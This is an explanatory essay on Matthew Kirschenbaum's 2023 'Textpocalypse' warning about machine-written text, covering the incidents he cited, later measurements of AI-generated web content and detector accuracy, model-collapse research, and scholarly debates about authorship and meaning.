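# Matthew Kirschenbaum's Warning of a "Textpocalypse" of Machine-Generated Writing

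## What the 2023 essay argues and the incidents it cites

"Textpocalypse" means a state in which machine-written text fills so much of digital media that people can no longer communicate there reliably in writing. The word comes from Matthew Kirschenbaum's essay *Prepare for the Textpocalypse*, published in The Atlantic on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kirschenbaum warned that programs like ChatGPT could flood the internet with text until human prose became the exception. Electronic Book Review's *Thoughts on the Textpocalypse* recounts that the essay followed a tweet he posted on 12 February and a lively thread of dystopian speculation.

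Kirschenbaum is a literary scholar who studies the tools people write with. The University of Virginia's *Matthew Kirschenbaum* lists three books of his own: *Mechanisms* (2008), which won the Modern Language Association's prize for a first book; *Track Changes* (2016), a literary history of word processing; and *Bitstreams* (2021), on digital literary heritage. He spent 25 years at the University of Maryland before moving to Virginia as Commonwealth Professor of Artificial Intelligence and English. Rare Book School's *Matthew G. Kirschenbaum* dates the move to 2025. In an April 2023 interview for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he told the historian Karin Wulf that writers had gone from spell check to grammar check to predictive text, and that generative AI would become part of their software in the same way.

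A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns which words tend to follow others from a huge body of text called its training data. When it gets a prompt (text to respond to), it predicts the next word or piece of a word, adds it, and repeats this until it has written a sentence or an article.

### The argument

The first premise of Kirschenbaum's argument is that plain text, stored as bare characters in a .txt file, is the easiest digital format to automate. People have been automating it in some form since the 1950s. Hobbyists in the 1980s loved it because it travelled well over slow modems, and advocates of low-carbon computing like it today because it works on any machine. Its simplicity also lets a computer take in text and produce text without human involvement. As Kirschenbaum put it to Wulf, text is a data type, which makes it "fungible, exchangeable, and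 subject to algorithmic transformation."

The essay also considers the demand for machine-generated text. "Content" here means writing and other media valued for filling space and drawing traffic or advertising. Kirschenbaum credits the columnist William Safire, who noticed this use of the word in the late 1990s, with observing that content need not be true to serve its purpose. It only has to exist or, as the media scholar Kate Eichhorn puts it, to circulate. A page earns advertising money from a click regardless of what the reader learns. Easily produced text is also useful to propagandists, and Kirschenbaum cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had shown how easily a model would write a distorted account of the events of 6 January 2021.

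The need for labour had limited the supply, because content farms, the companies that publish low-quality prose in bulk, still needed underemployed writers to produce it. Language models do that work for almost nothing. A week before the essay appeared, OpenAI had also released an API for ChatGPT, which lets other software request text without a person typing the prompt. Kirschenbaum asks, rhetorically, what incentive a company will have to hold back once it can automate and scale up the writing. The later history of his own examples provides several answers.

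An API lets one program's output serve as another's prompt, in an exchange that can run without end. Kirschenbaum calls the result "gray goo, but for the written word," after a nanotechnology scenario in which self-copying machines consume everything around them. Because developers collect much of their training data from the open web, later models would learn partly from the writing of earlier ones. In *Txt*, an October 2023 episode of the podcast High Theory, he discussed the gray goo alongside the Dead Internet Theory, the idea that most online activity now comes from machines. The endless loop is the most vivid part of the argument but the least necessary, because people with a motive can start a flood by hand when text is easy to produce.

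Kirschenbaum draws on Finn Brunton's 2013 history of spam, which describes networks of automatically filled blogs and junk emails assembled from Project Gutenberg classics to get past filters. He takes this history as proof that text on the web had been generating itself for years. But the same history can also be used against his warning. Email survived 120 billion spam messages a day because, as Kirschenbaum concedes, the safeguards more or less work. His warning therefore depends heavily on the new kind of text getting past safeguards that stopped the old kind, a claim he makes in a single hedged sentence.

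The essay's argument also covers text other than prose. For years people described the web as "read-write," since they could post and edit as well as read. Kirschenbaum expected a "write-write web," which writes and rewrites itself. He reasons that nearly everything online is text at some level, including the code that tells a browser how to lay out a page, the messages that browsers and servers exchange, and the metadata that labels a photograph or video. A model that writes English can also write code, so machines could in principle alter the structure of the web as well as the articles on it, though none of the incidents in the essay involves such a change.

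### What it predicts and what it only imagines

Kirschenbaum raises the essay's most dramatic outcome, a tide of text that makes digital communication "functionally impossible," only in the opening question. He mentions billions of posts a day in another question beginning "What if," and writes that human documents "could" become rarities that people preserve like a calligrapher's pen strokes. He defines the textpocalypse more modestly, as a state in which machine-written language is the norm. Machines could write most of the text on the web while people still wrote to each other without trouble.

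Four claims are definite enough to test, and Kirschenbaum commits himself to them in varying degrees:

1. Machine-written text becomes the norm and human prose the exception. This "may quickly" happen.
2. Nobody finds a reliable way to flag and filter it. There "may prove" to be none.
3. It enters the training data of later models. This happens "inevitably," once people publish it in bulk.
4. Readers can no longer presume that a person wrote what they are reading. They "may not always" be able to.

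The first claim has no date or unit. It could refer to the share of new web pages, of all pages, or of what people actually read, and any measured share of machine text depends on which of these the researchers chose. The fourth claim is so cautious that one undisclosed machine-written article would nearly satisfy it. It is worth testing only if it means that readers can no longer sensibly assume a human wrote what they are reading. Nobody could measure Kirschenbaum's most unqualified prediction, that writing "will become estranged from us."

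### The hard and soft versions

Wulf asked how readers would know whether a person or a machine had written a text. Kirschenbaum replied that within ten years, by 2033, people would be unable to tell and would hardly care, an answer he called "willfully provocative." He then described two versions of the scenario. The hard version is lurid, with robots publishing tsunamis of text. In the soft version, AI spreads quietly through word processors and office software until the vast majority of what people write is a hybrid of human and machine writing. At best, a thinking person reworks what the model produces.

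Much of the essay is already about the soft version of the textpocalypse. Kirschenbaum quotes an editor at *Outside* magazine who quickly wrote 300 words of humour over a beer during the Super Bowl, and he says generative AI first takes hold in this kind of routine writing, done to order and on deadline. His own essay took 941 minutes of editing and about 60 revisions. He does not think ChatGPT could have done it better, but he worries that this might not matter.

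Counting machine-written pages would test the hard version but tell us little about the soft one, since text that a person and a model wrote together is neither wholly human nor wholly machine-written. The ten-year forecast also has two parts, and one could be true without the other. Readers might fail to spot machine text and still care a great deal about it. Kirschenbaum partly concedes this later in the interview, where he expects some writers and publishers to label their work "100% human," much as food is labeled organic, which would be worthwhile only if some readers care.

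Kirschenbaum also told Wulf that websites might rewrite themselves for each visitor using data that advertisers already collect, a possibility that fits neither version neatly. He was less gloomy in conversation than in print. He admitted to some excitement about the new tools and thought it would be a mistake for the humanities to only resist them.

### The five incidents

Kirschenbaum cites five main incidents, four of them from the winter in which he was writing. Such cases can show that something happens, and often why people do it, but not how common it is. These five came to light because somebody disclosed the machine's role or because it was evident from the text, so the sample excludes cases that nobody noticed. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, make the same distinction about more recent publishing scandals. They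 argue that the scandals prove such things occur but cannot account for effects across a market.

The earliest case dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, further trained the open-source model GPT-J on about three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and let it post there. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports that ten bots made 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which by Kilcher's account was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. The bots made more than 30,000 posts over several days, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Kilcher called it a "prank," and the video about it earned no advertising money.

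Kirschenbaum writes that "exactly that scenario" of machines prompting machines had played out here on a small scale. This overstates the likeness, because one person built the bots, released them among human users and switched them off again. The case is more interesting as a test of whether readers notice bots. The Next Web describes how users grew suspicious of one prolific account that displayed the flag of the Seychelles, partly because it kept posting empty replies. Some suspected a bot and others blamed undercover government officials. Most never realised that other bots were running at the same time. Kilcher also pointed out that the method would fail on most websites, which require a login, and that even 4chan eventually blocked him. The model spread further than its posts, with over 1,400 downloads before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, disabled access.

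The technology news site CNET provides the best evidence for the premise about content. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* reports that from November 2022 the site published 77 explainers on personal finance that its staff had written with an in-house AI tool, about 1% of its output over the period. One of them told savers that $10,000 at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when the right answer is $300. Kirschenbaum says that more than half of the stories contained errors, which matches the count in Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* of 41 corrected stories out of 77. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a "small number" needed substantial corrections. Others had faults such as incomplete company names, and in at least one article editors replaced phrases that were "not entirely original." The audit covered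 only the AI-assisted stories, so their error rate can't be compared with that of human-written ones. The stories also combined human and machine writing, since editors generated the outlines and then expanded and edited the drafts, but missed the mistakes.

CNET's motive for publishing machine-written articles is unusually well documented. The Verge found in January 2023 that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, makes its money by ranking high in Google searches and collecting a fee when a visitor signs up for a financial product. Industry estimates put the fee for one new credit card at around $250, with some as high as $900. At those rates, an article that costs almost nothing to produce can be profitable without being good. Some of CNET's own staff told The Verge that they could not always tell which stories a machine had written. Public outcry and the errors led CNET to pause the tool in January.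 The pause is one answer to Kirschenbaum's question about incentives, but not a lasting one, since Mia Sato reported for The Verge that Red Ventures was preparing to bring the tool back by late February.

Clarkesworld, a science-fiction magazine that pays 12 cents a word, was flooded with apparently machine-written stories in early 2023. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had noticed about 50 in December 2022 and roughly twice that in January, according to Marketplace. In mid-February, Clarke's *A Concerning Trend* (2023) reported that 38% of the month's submissions had led to bans for spam, a category that also includes plagiarism. By noon on 20 February the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, and Clarke closed submissions, as he explained in NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). He blamed "side hustle culture", in which people with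 online followings told others that ChatGPT could make them quick money and gave them lists of magazines to try. The figures rest on Clarke's own judgement, and he keeps his methods secret so that spammers can't adapt. They also come from a magazine that paid well and was always open to submissions, which Clarke says is the kind spammers favoured.

Kirschenbaum's account ends with the closure, but the magazine reopened the following month. Clarke, who also writes its submission software, added an automated check that sends suspicious stories to a separate queue, which he reads himself. He bans an author only when he is certain. Some flagged stories turned out to be human work, and the magazine published them. In a May 2025 post on the blog that also carries *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) wrote that the system had withstood surges far worse than the one that shut the magazine.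 This counts against the second of the four claims, at least for one editor willing to do a great deal of extra work. Still, he increasingly faces the soft version. The first waves of AI submissions were wholly generated, but Clarke now sees a quick shift towards partly generated stories. In 2025 the magazine received about 130 more submissions a month than the year before, excluding the AI-generated ones that led to bans. The number he found suspicious but was unsure about also rose by about 130 a month.

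On Amazon the evidence in early 2023 was thinner. Reuters' *ChatGPT launches boom in AI-written e-books on Amazon* counted just over 200 e-books in the Kindle store by mid-February that listed ChatGPT as an author or co-author. The count included only books that disclosed ChatGPT's role, and Amazon did not then require anyone to disclose the use of AI, as South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT-written books are flooding Amazon* notes. Reuters thought a full tally nearly impossible. Kirschenbaum's explanation was that at this scale even a handful of sales would turn a profit. Later evidence is consistent with this. One seller has listed 445 books written entirely by ChatGPT, some of which have never sold a copy, and aims to add ten a week, according to Peter Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Ten a week is the most Amazon allows. The company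 introduced a cap on new titles and since 2023 has required publishers to tell it about AI-generated content, as OPB's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI ‘scam’ books* (2024) reports. Publishers can tell Amazon without telling readers. None of the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled disclosed any AI text to buyers, though a fifth of them, with about 12% of the sales, contained a substantial amount.

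The last case is an email about community and inclusion that an equity and diversity office at Vanderbilt University sent on 16 February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. A parenthesis in smaller type at the end credited the message as a "paraphrase" from ChatGPT, NBC Palm Springs (2023) reported. Kirschenbaum calls the email campus-wide, but it went only to Peabody College, one part of the university, according to the student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023). He also writes that the university acknowledged using ChatGPT, but the acknowledgment came from the office, and a university spokesperson said that Vanderbilt does not use AI to generate its messages. The email had skipped the college's usual review, and two deans stepped back from their posts two days after it went out. They returned on 11 April, The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) reported.

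Without the parenthesis, readers would have had little evidence that the email was written with ChatGPT. It referred to several "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been one, and it hardly mentioned anything specific to Vanderbilt, but a hurried administrator could have done the same. The Vanderbilt Hustler ran the text through OpenAI's own detector, which rated it likely AI-generated. The newspaper's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) noted that, by OpenAI's figures, the tool caught only 26% of machine-written text. Students cared very much once they knew. One whose sister attended Michigan State called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting," and another said it was hard to take the message seriously when the sender hadn't put real thoughts into words. Two months later Kirschenbaum predicted that within ten years readers would hardly mind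 machine-written text.

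## How the predictions have fared in measurements and experiments

### How much of the web is machine-written

Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, an analysis from October 2025, estimated that new machine-written articles on the web overtook human-written ones in November 2024. Graphite is a marketing firm that helps clients rank in search engines. It took English-language articles from Common Crawl, a free web archive that AI developers also use for training, and ran each one through Surfer, a detector that estimates whether a text was machine-written. It counted an article as machine-written if Surfer attributed more than half of it to AI. The sample included only dated articles and lists of at least 100 words, and left out shop pages, forum threads and social media. The analysis is nevertheless the source of the most repeated statistic about machine-written text,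 that it makes up half of everything new on the web. Writing for the technology site Dataconomy, Çelebi (2025) wrongly reported the result as 52% of "all new written content on the internet."

Graphite has since replaced the analysis with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covers 55,400 articles up to March 2026 and averages the results of three detectors. The machine-written share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, and it has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. Each also missed, on average, fewer than 2% of the articles that Graphite had three recent models write. But Graphite did not test the detectors on model drafts that a person had reworked, and one detector, Pangram, found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of the web articles.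 Either few people publish such text or Pangram usually classifies it as human-written or machine-written, so the study provides little evidence about Kirschenbaum's soft version.

A detector's mistakes shift an estimate in a predictable way. The texts it flags are the machine texts it catches plus the human texts it flags by mistake, so one can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

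The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine texts that it catches. If a detector flags 52% of articles and catches 99% of machine texts, the true share of machine-generated articles is 50.5% with a false positive rate of 4%, and 47.2% with a rate of 10%. Even the higher rate would leave Graphite's estimate of "half" roughly unchanged. Errors matter much more when the flagged share is small, because false positives then make up more of it.

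Most web pages are not new articles, and wider samples give lower figures. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl through Open Pangram, a free detector related to the commercial one. The detector flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 sample. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT, and the detector flagged more than a third of those with a later publication date. The second figure is less reliable because, as Pew points out, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and they are not a random selection.

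Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million web pages in all languages, archived between 2019 and August 2026. They used the same detector, added a second one for English, and corrected for errors with a more elaborate version of the formula above. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when language models had produced hardly any online text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of all pages, and 32.8% of English pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

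The two studies used the same main detector, but their estimates for English pages differ by a factor of three. Missed machine text explains little of the gap. Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text in one benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used. Correcting for that detection rate and 1% false alarms would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%. The teams also set the detector differently. It flagged about 1% of English pages from before ChatGPT for Pew and 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues, who also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Together, the studies support only a broad estimate that AI wrote or helped write between a tenth and a third of English pages in mid-2026.

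The global figure also has weaknesses. Open Pangram detected only 36% of non-English machine text in testing, so the estimate for languages other than English depends on a large correction. The second detector did barely better than guessing on real web pages.

Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. This is compatible with the plateau Graphite found. If half of new articles are machine-written, the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages are added. Graphite also did not count business and product pages, where use of AI may still be spreading.

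Two other teams estimated how many websites contain machine-generated text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and judged each page by its longest paragraph. By May 2025, the detector Pangram classified roughly 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, used a stricter definition and counted a site only if nearly all of its informative prose came from a model. They scored 15 pages per site, which reduced false alarms to 0.12% of sites. Among sites that Common Crawl first archived in early 2026, 20.9% met the definition, up from 2.0% in late 2022. This is a lower bound, because their detector misses text from the newest models.

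Their data also support Kirschenbaum's argument about content. Four-fifths of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with three-fifths of the others. One group of 18 sites that shared an advertising account had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, as estimating that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. None of the counts above comes near that share. Machine-written text is now as common as human text among new English articles, but not yet the norm on the web as a whole.

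### What people are likely to read

These samples give a page that nobody visits the same weight as a newspaper's front page. Visokay and colleagues therefore ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the highest-ranked sites, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked sites, which include personal sites and those of hair salons and roofing contractors. For American government and university pages (.gov and .edu), the figure was about 6%.

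Search results are closer to what people see. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Surfer classified 14% of the articles as machine-written, but only 7% of the top-ranked articles. Graphite had measured a 4.2% false positive rate for Surfer elsewhere. If that rate holds here, correcting for it lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. Among articles cited by ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, the uncorrected share was 18%.

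A 2025 study by He and Govindan covered 10,000 how-to searches on Microsoft's Bing. In 44% of them, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Bing seems to filter out fewer such sites than Google, but the two studies used different queries and definitions, so they don't show that Google filters better. Neither study counted clicks.

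The amount of AI text in newspapers depends heavily on the paper. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,000 online articles from about 1,500 papers in the summer of 2025. The detector they used, Pangram, labelled 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly machine-written. At papers with a circulation above 100,000 the share was 1.7%, although the circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and covered only about half of the papers. In a separate sample from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same papers. The team read 200 flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. The study's main weakness is that it relies on one detector, and some of the researchers work for the company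 that makes it. A second commercial detector gave the same result as Pangram on 88% of 1,000 test articles.

People who mostly read large newspapers and the top Google results therefore still see far more human writing than machine writing, but those who search for instructions on Bing or read a small local paper have less reason to assume that a human wrote the text.

### Whether anyone can tell

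Kirschenbaum doubted that anyone would find a reliable way to flag and filter machine text. The best detectors are now good at flagging it in ordinary passages. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages, from résumés to novel excerpts, and on machine-written counterparts from four models. Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Two commercial rivals wrongly flagged at most about 1% of the longer human texts. A free detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a research brief from BFI, the Chicago institute that published the paper. All three commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. This seriously limits their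 use on comments and short reviews.

A later test by the research institute Epoch AI had similar results. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages from before ChatGPT as machine-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). None of the three missed more than 0.7% of machine text written from a simple prompt. These figures don't cover text disguised to avoid detection, which spammers have a strong incentive to produce.

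Cost is another obstacle to filtering the whole web. The free detector from He and Govindan worked well in 2025, but it identified none of the 67 new sites they built in September 2026 with the updated AI tool from Wix, a website builder. Pangram's paid detector identified all 67, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one. A search engine company might be able to pay that, but most researchers and small publishers could not. Kirschenbaum's doubt about filtering was therefore too strong as a claim about technology, though it may hold for most people who would want a filter.

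Human readers vary even more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify machine-written self-descriptions. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Elsewhere, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Teaching experience does not help much either. In a study that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

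But people who use language models for their own writing can be excellent at detecting machine-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked annotators to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or machine-written and explain each decision. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, which beat most of the software in the study. They looked for words that models overuse, but also for subtler qualities that software struggles to assess. The test was narrow, since it relied on five people and covered only English non-fiction and models from 2024. Still, it counts against a strong reading of the essay's claim that readers may lose the ability to presume a human author, because some readers can learn to tell the difference even if most currently can't.

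Text written jointly by people and AI is harder to classify, partly because it has no obvious right answer. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written with current models, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and the other detector 34%. The 34% rate is poor if the aim is to detect any AI involvement, but a teacher who allows AI for polishing would not want every such text flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) finds that commercial detectors penalise acceptable AI-assisted editing of published abstracts, and that English learners who use AI to translate face an added risk. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors also do badly at judging single sentences when authorship alternates often or a person has edited the machine-generated sentences.

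The same review summarises a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged English-test essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays as machine-written, while the detectors rarely misjudged native speakers' writing. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that its own tool showed a significant gap only in texts of under 300 words. *Style as a Confound* (2026) adds that most such research compares different groups of writers, so differences in subject and personal style could account for part of the gap. The 98% figure is a poor guide to the best detectors of 2026, but a detector with a low average error rate could still have a much higher one for a particular group.

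In the University of Maryland interview *How Matthew Kirschenbaum Sees AI's Impact* (2025), Kirschenbaum rejected using detection software in teaching. He called it "not nearly reliable enough," especially for students who write in non-standard English, and said he did not want to be "a cop in the classroom." The tests above weaken his objection about reliability more than his objection to policing students. Even so, small error rates can produce many false accusations. He and Govindan calculate that if 5% of websites were mostly machine-written, a detector with 1% false alarms would be wrong about one in six of the sites it flagged. The same arithmetic applies to essays. Unlike plagiarism software, which can point to the copied source, a detector gives an accused student nothing to check.

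In October 2026, days after awarding its prize, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated, Visokay and colleagues report. The author denied using AI, and the detector's score could not settle whether that was true.

### Feedback into training

Kirschenbaum's most confident prediction was that machine text would end up in the training data of later models. It has, since developers train models on Common Crawl, where AI has written or edited perhaps a quarter of the pages. Researchers fear this could cause "model collapse," a loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. UTS (2026) mentions another name for it, "Habsburg AI."

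In a simple example of the mechanism, a program draws 100 random samples from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 samples from the new curve, and repeats the process. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance (a measure of spread) averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. The samples are slightly closer overall to their own mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is on average 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37% of the original. A few runs with much higher variance raise that average, and a typical run ends with only about 13%. Rare values disappear first, and later generations cannot recover them.

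Language models degraded when trained on machine-generated text in experiments that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it produce similar text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data.

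The worst results depended on discarding the human data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all earlier data, human and machine-written, and added each new generation's output. Their models did not collapse. The bell curve doesn't collapse either if each generation is fitted to every sample so far, including the original 100. Each new batch then makes up a smaller part of the whole and shifts the curve less, so the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original.

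Researchers have since disagreed about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, showed for simplified models that even one machine-made example in a thousand can stop further data from improving the result. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research and argued that the catastrophic predictions assume conditions that developers do not create in practice. The web is closer to Gerstgrasser's accumulating data than to Shumailov's chain of models, since old human text remains available. But later models need new human text too. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein said that models are smart because of what people put on the web without their help, and asked what later models would train on if people stopped.

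A loss of variety is already measurable in web text. In Dolezal and colleagues' sample from the Internet Archive, AI-generated and AI-assisted sites were more similar to one another in meaning than human-written sites were, with an average similarity score a third higher. The team found no significant rise in factual errors or in uniformity of style as AI text spread, but with only 33 monthly samples it could easily have missed a modest one. It is also unclear whether models degrade when trained on text from a mixture of other companies' models, as found on the web, or mainly when trained on their own output.

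Machine-generated text is a more immediate problem for people who study human language. Robyn Speer's wordfreq, a database of how often people use words in some 40 languages, drew on sources such as Wikipedia, subtitles, news and the web. Speer stopped updating it in 2024 and wrote that generative AI had polluted the data. In the Maryland interview, Kirschenbaum called the shutdown "an alarm bell" and presented machine text as the reason, but Speer also cited decisions by Twitter and Reddit to close off or charge for data that used to be free.

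Pew's figures clearly show the pollution. Bestvater and colleagues counted a set of words that language models favour, such as "delve," "tapestry" and "pivotal," on pages published since ChatGPT's launch. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the frequency of these words rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 words, and em dashes nearly doubled. A linguist with only the web as evidence could not tell how much of that change came from people, even if every future model were better than the last.

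## Later arguments about authorship and meaning, and the critics

### The "Again Theory" forum

In June 2023, Kirschenbaum edited *Again Theory*, a forum on whether machine-written text means anything, made up of short essays on the blog of the humanities journal *Critical Inquiry*. Its subtitle mentions "stochastic parrots," a disparaging name for language models from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that a model strings words together with no intention to communicate.

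The main title echoes "Against Theory," a 1982 article by Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. They held that a text means only what its author intended, so critics need no theory to connect the two. Their famous example is a walker on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave then leaves the second stanza below it. The walker can suppose that someone meant to write the poem, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea. If the marks are instead an effect of erosion, Knapp and Michaels argue, they only look like words. Because they thought language without intention was impossible, they concluded that a computer can speak only if it can intend something.

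By starting from this article, Kirschenbaum puts the language model in the place of the wave. Knapp and Michaels had not changed their minds by 2023. Katz (2023) writes in *Presence in Language Learning Models* that, in their view, ChatGPT's output is not really text, and people who find meaning in it are under a delusion, though sometimes a pleasant one.

Lisa Siraganian, another contributor, had already defended this position in *Against Theory, now with bots!* (2021). She argues there against two legal scholars, Ronald Collins and David Skover, who want the US Constitution's protection of free speech to cover the output of programs such as Siri. They argue that the person who receives a message gives it its meaning, so it doesn't matter that the program intended nothing. Siraganian replies that a reader who mistakes an accident for a message doesn't make it one. She also points out that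 companies like Google could escape much regulation if courts treated their products' output as protected speech. That is a good reason for caution even if her theory of meaning is wrong.

In his contribution to the forum, *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Underwood (2023) took nearly the opposite view. For much of the twentieth century, linguists, critics and anthropologists argued that language is a shared system that shapes what individuals can think and say. For example, Roland Barthes described a text as a blend of earlier writings, none of them original. Computer scientists had mostly tried to imitate individual minds, but language models have succeeded by imitating a huge body of writing. Underwood enjoys the irony that humanists who grew up on such theories now cite the stochastic parrots paper against language models.

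He also admits that to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, OpenAI had to train the model to treat a prompt as an instruction from someone else and not just as text to continue. Models work better when they keep track of who is speaking, so even machine-generated text needs something like an author.

The success of language models shows that a program can learn a great deal about how people use words without having anything of its own to say. It doesn't show that meaning can exist without any intention, because people who meant something wrote most of the training data. It also can't refute Knapp and Michaels, because they define language as intentional. The weaker part of their case is their example of a wave that writes Wordsworth, which would be a freak coincidence. A model produces readable sentences every time, because it learned from human sentences and usually because a person asked for them,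 so neither "someone meant this" nor "this is an accident" describes its output well.

Katz, who teaches writing, finds the frame too narrow. If a text means what its writer intends, he asks, what does a student essay mean when the student mainly intends to complete an assignment and get a decent grade? *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a study of shows that Google's NotebookLM produced, some of them from an empty PDF, offers a simpler reply. Critics have always argued over whether to study the author's intention, the text, its context or its readers, and according to the study, only the author's intention is missing when a machine writes. The argument continues in the same journal, where Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, holds that models calculate meaning in a way fundamentally different from human language, even where the results look alike.

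Kirschenbaum's warning does not depend on whether machine-generated text counts as language. Either way, CNET's false figure for a year's interest could mislead a saver, and a magazine editor has to read a machine-written story before rejecting it.

### Readers who stop asking

Hannes Bajohr, a literary scholar at Berkeley who also wrote for the forum, has done the most to develop the idea of the textpocalypse into a theory of reading. His starting point in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (2024) is that readers who know nothing about a text's origin assume that a human wrote it and wanted to say something.

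Readers' default assumption that a text has a human author became visible once computers could also produce texts. In 1960 Theo Lutz, a student in Stuttgart, had a computer assemble a poem from Christmas vocabulary and published it in a youth magazine under the name "electronus." One reader complained about modern poets, another was delighted to see something modern at last, and a third did not understand the poem but felt there was something behind it. Only one of the readers whose letters the magazine printed realised that a computer had written it.

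Bajohr expects this trust to give way to doubt as machine text multiplies, and cites Kirschenbaum's essay for the scale of the increase. Doubt about an advertisement bothers a reader little, but it is more unpleasant when the text is a love letter or a lawyer's letter about one's own case. Certificates and disclosure laws can't remove the doubt, because a reader can always wonder whether a particular writer evaded them. Bajohr argues that people can't live with permanent doubt, so they may eventually stop asking who or what wrote a text and attend only to what it says. He calls this condition "post-artificial." People already read street signs this way, and come close to it with weather forecasts. He expects blog posts, brochures and even some newspaper articles to follow.

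This closely resembles Kirschenbaum's forecast that by 2033 readers will neither know nor much care, but Bajohr explains the indifference and sets no date. He also makes an exception for literature, because readers associate it with a particular person more strongly than they do other writing. Formulaic genre fiction might become post-artificial fairly soon. Memoirs, personal essays, and experimental writing too odd for a model to predict would take longer, and some authors might advertise their books as human-made. Kirschenbaum imagined the same kind of label in his interview with Wulf.

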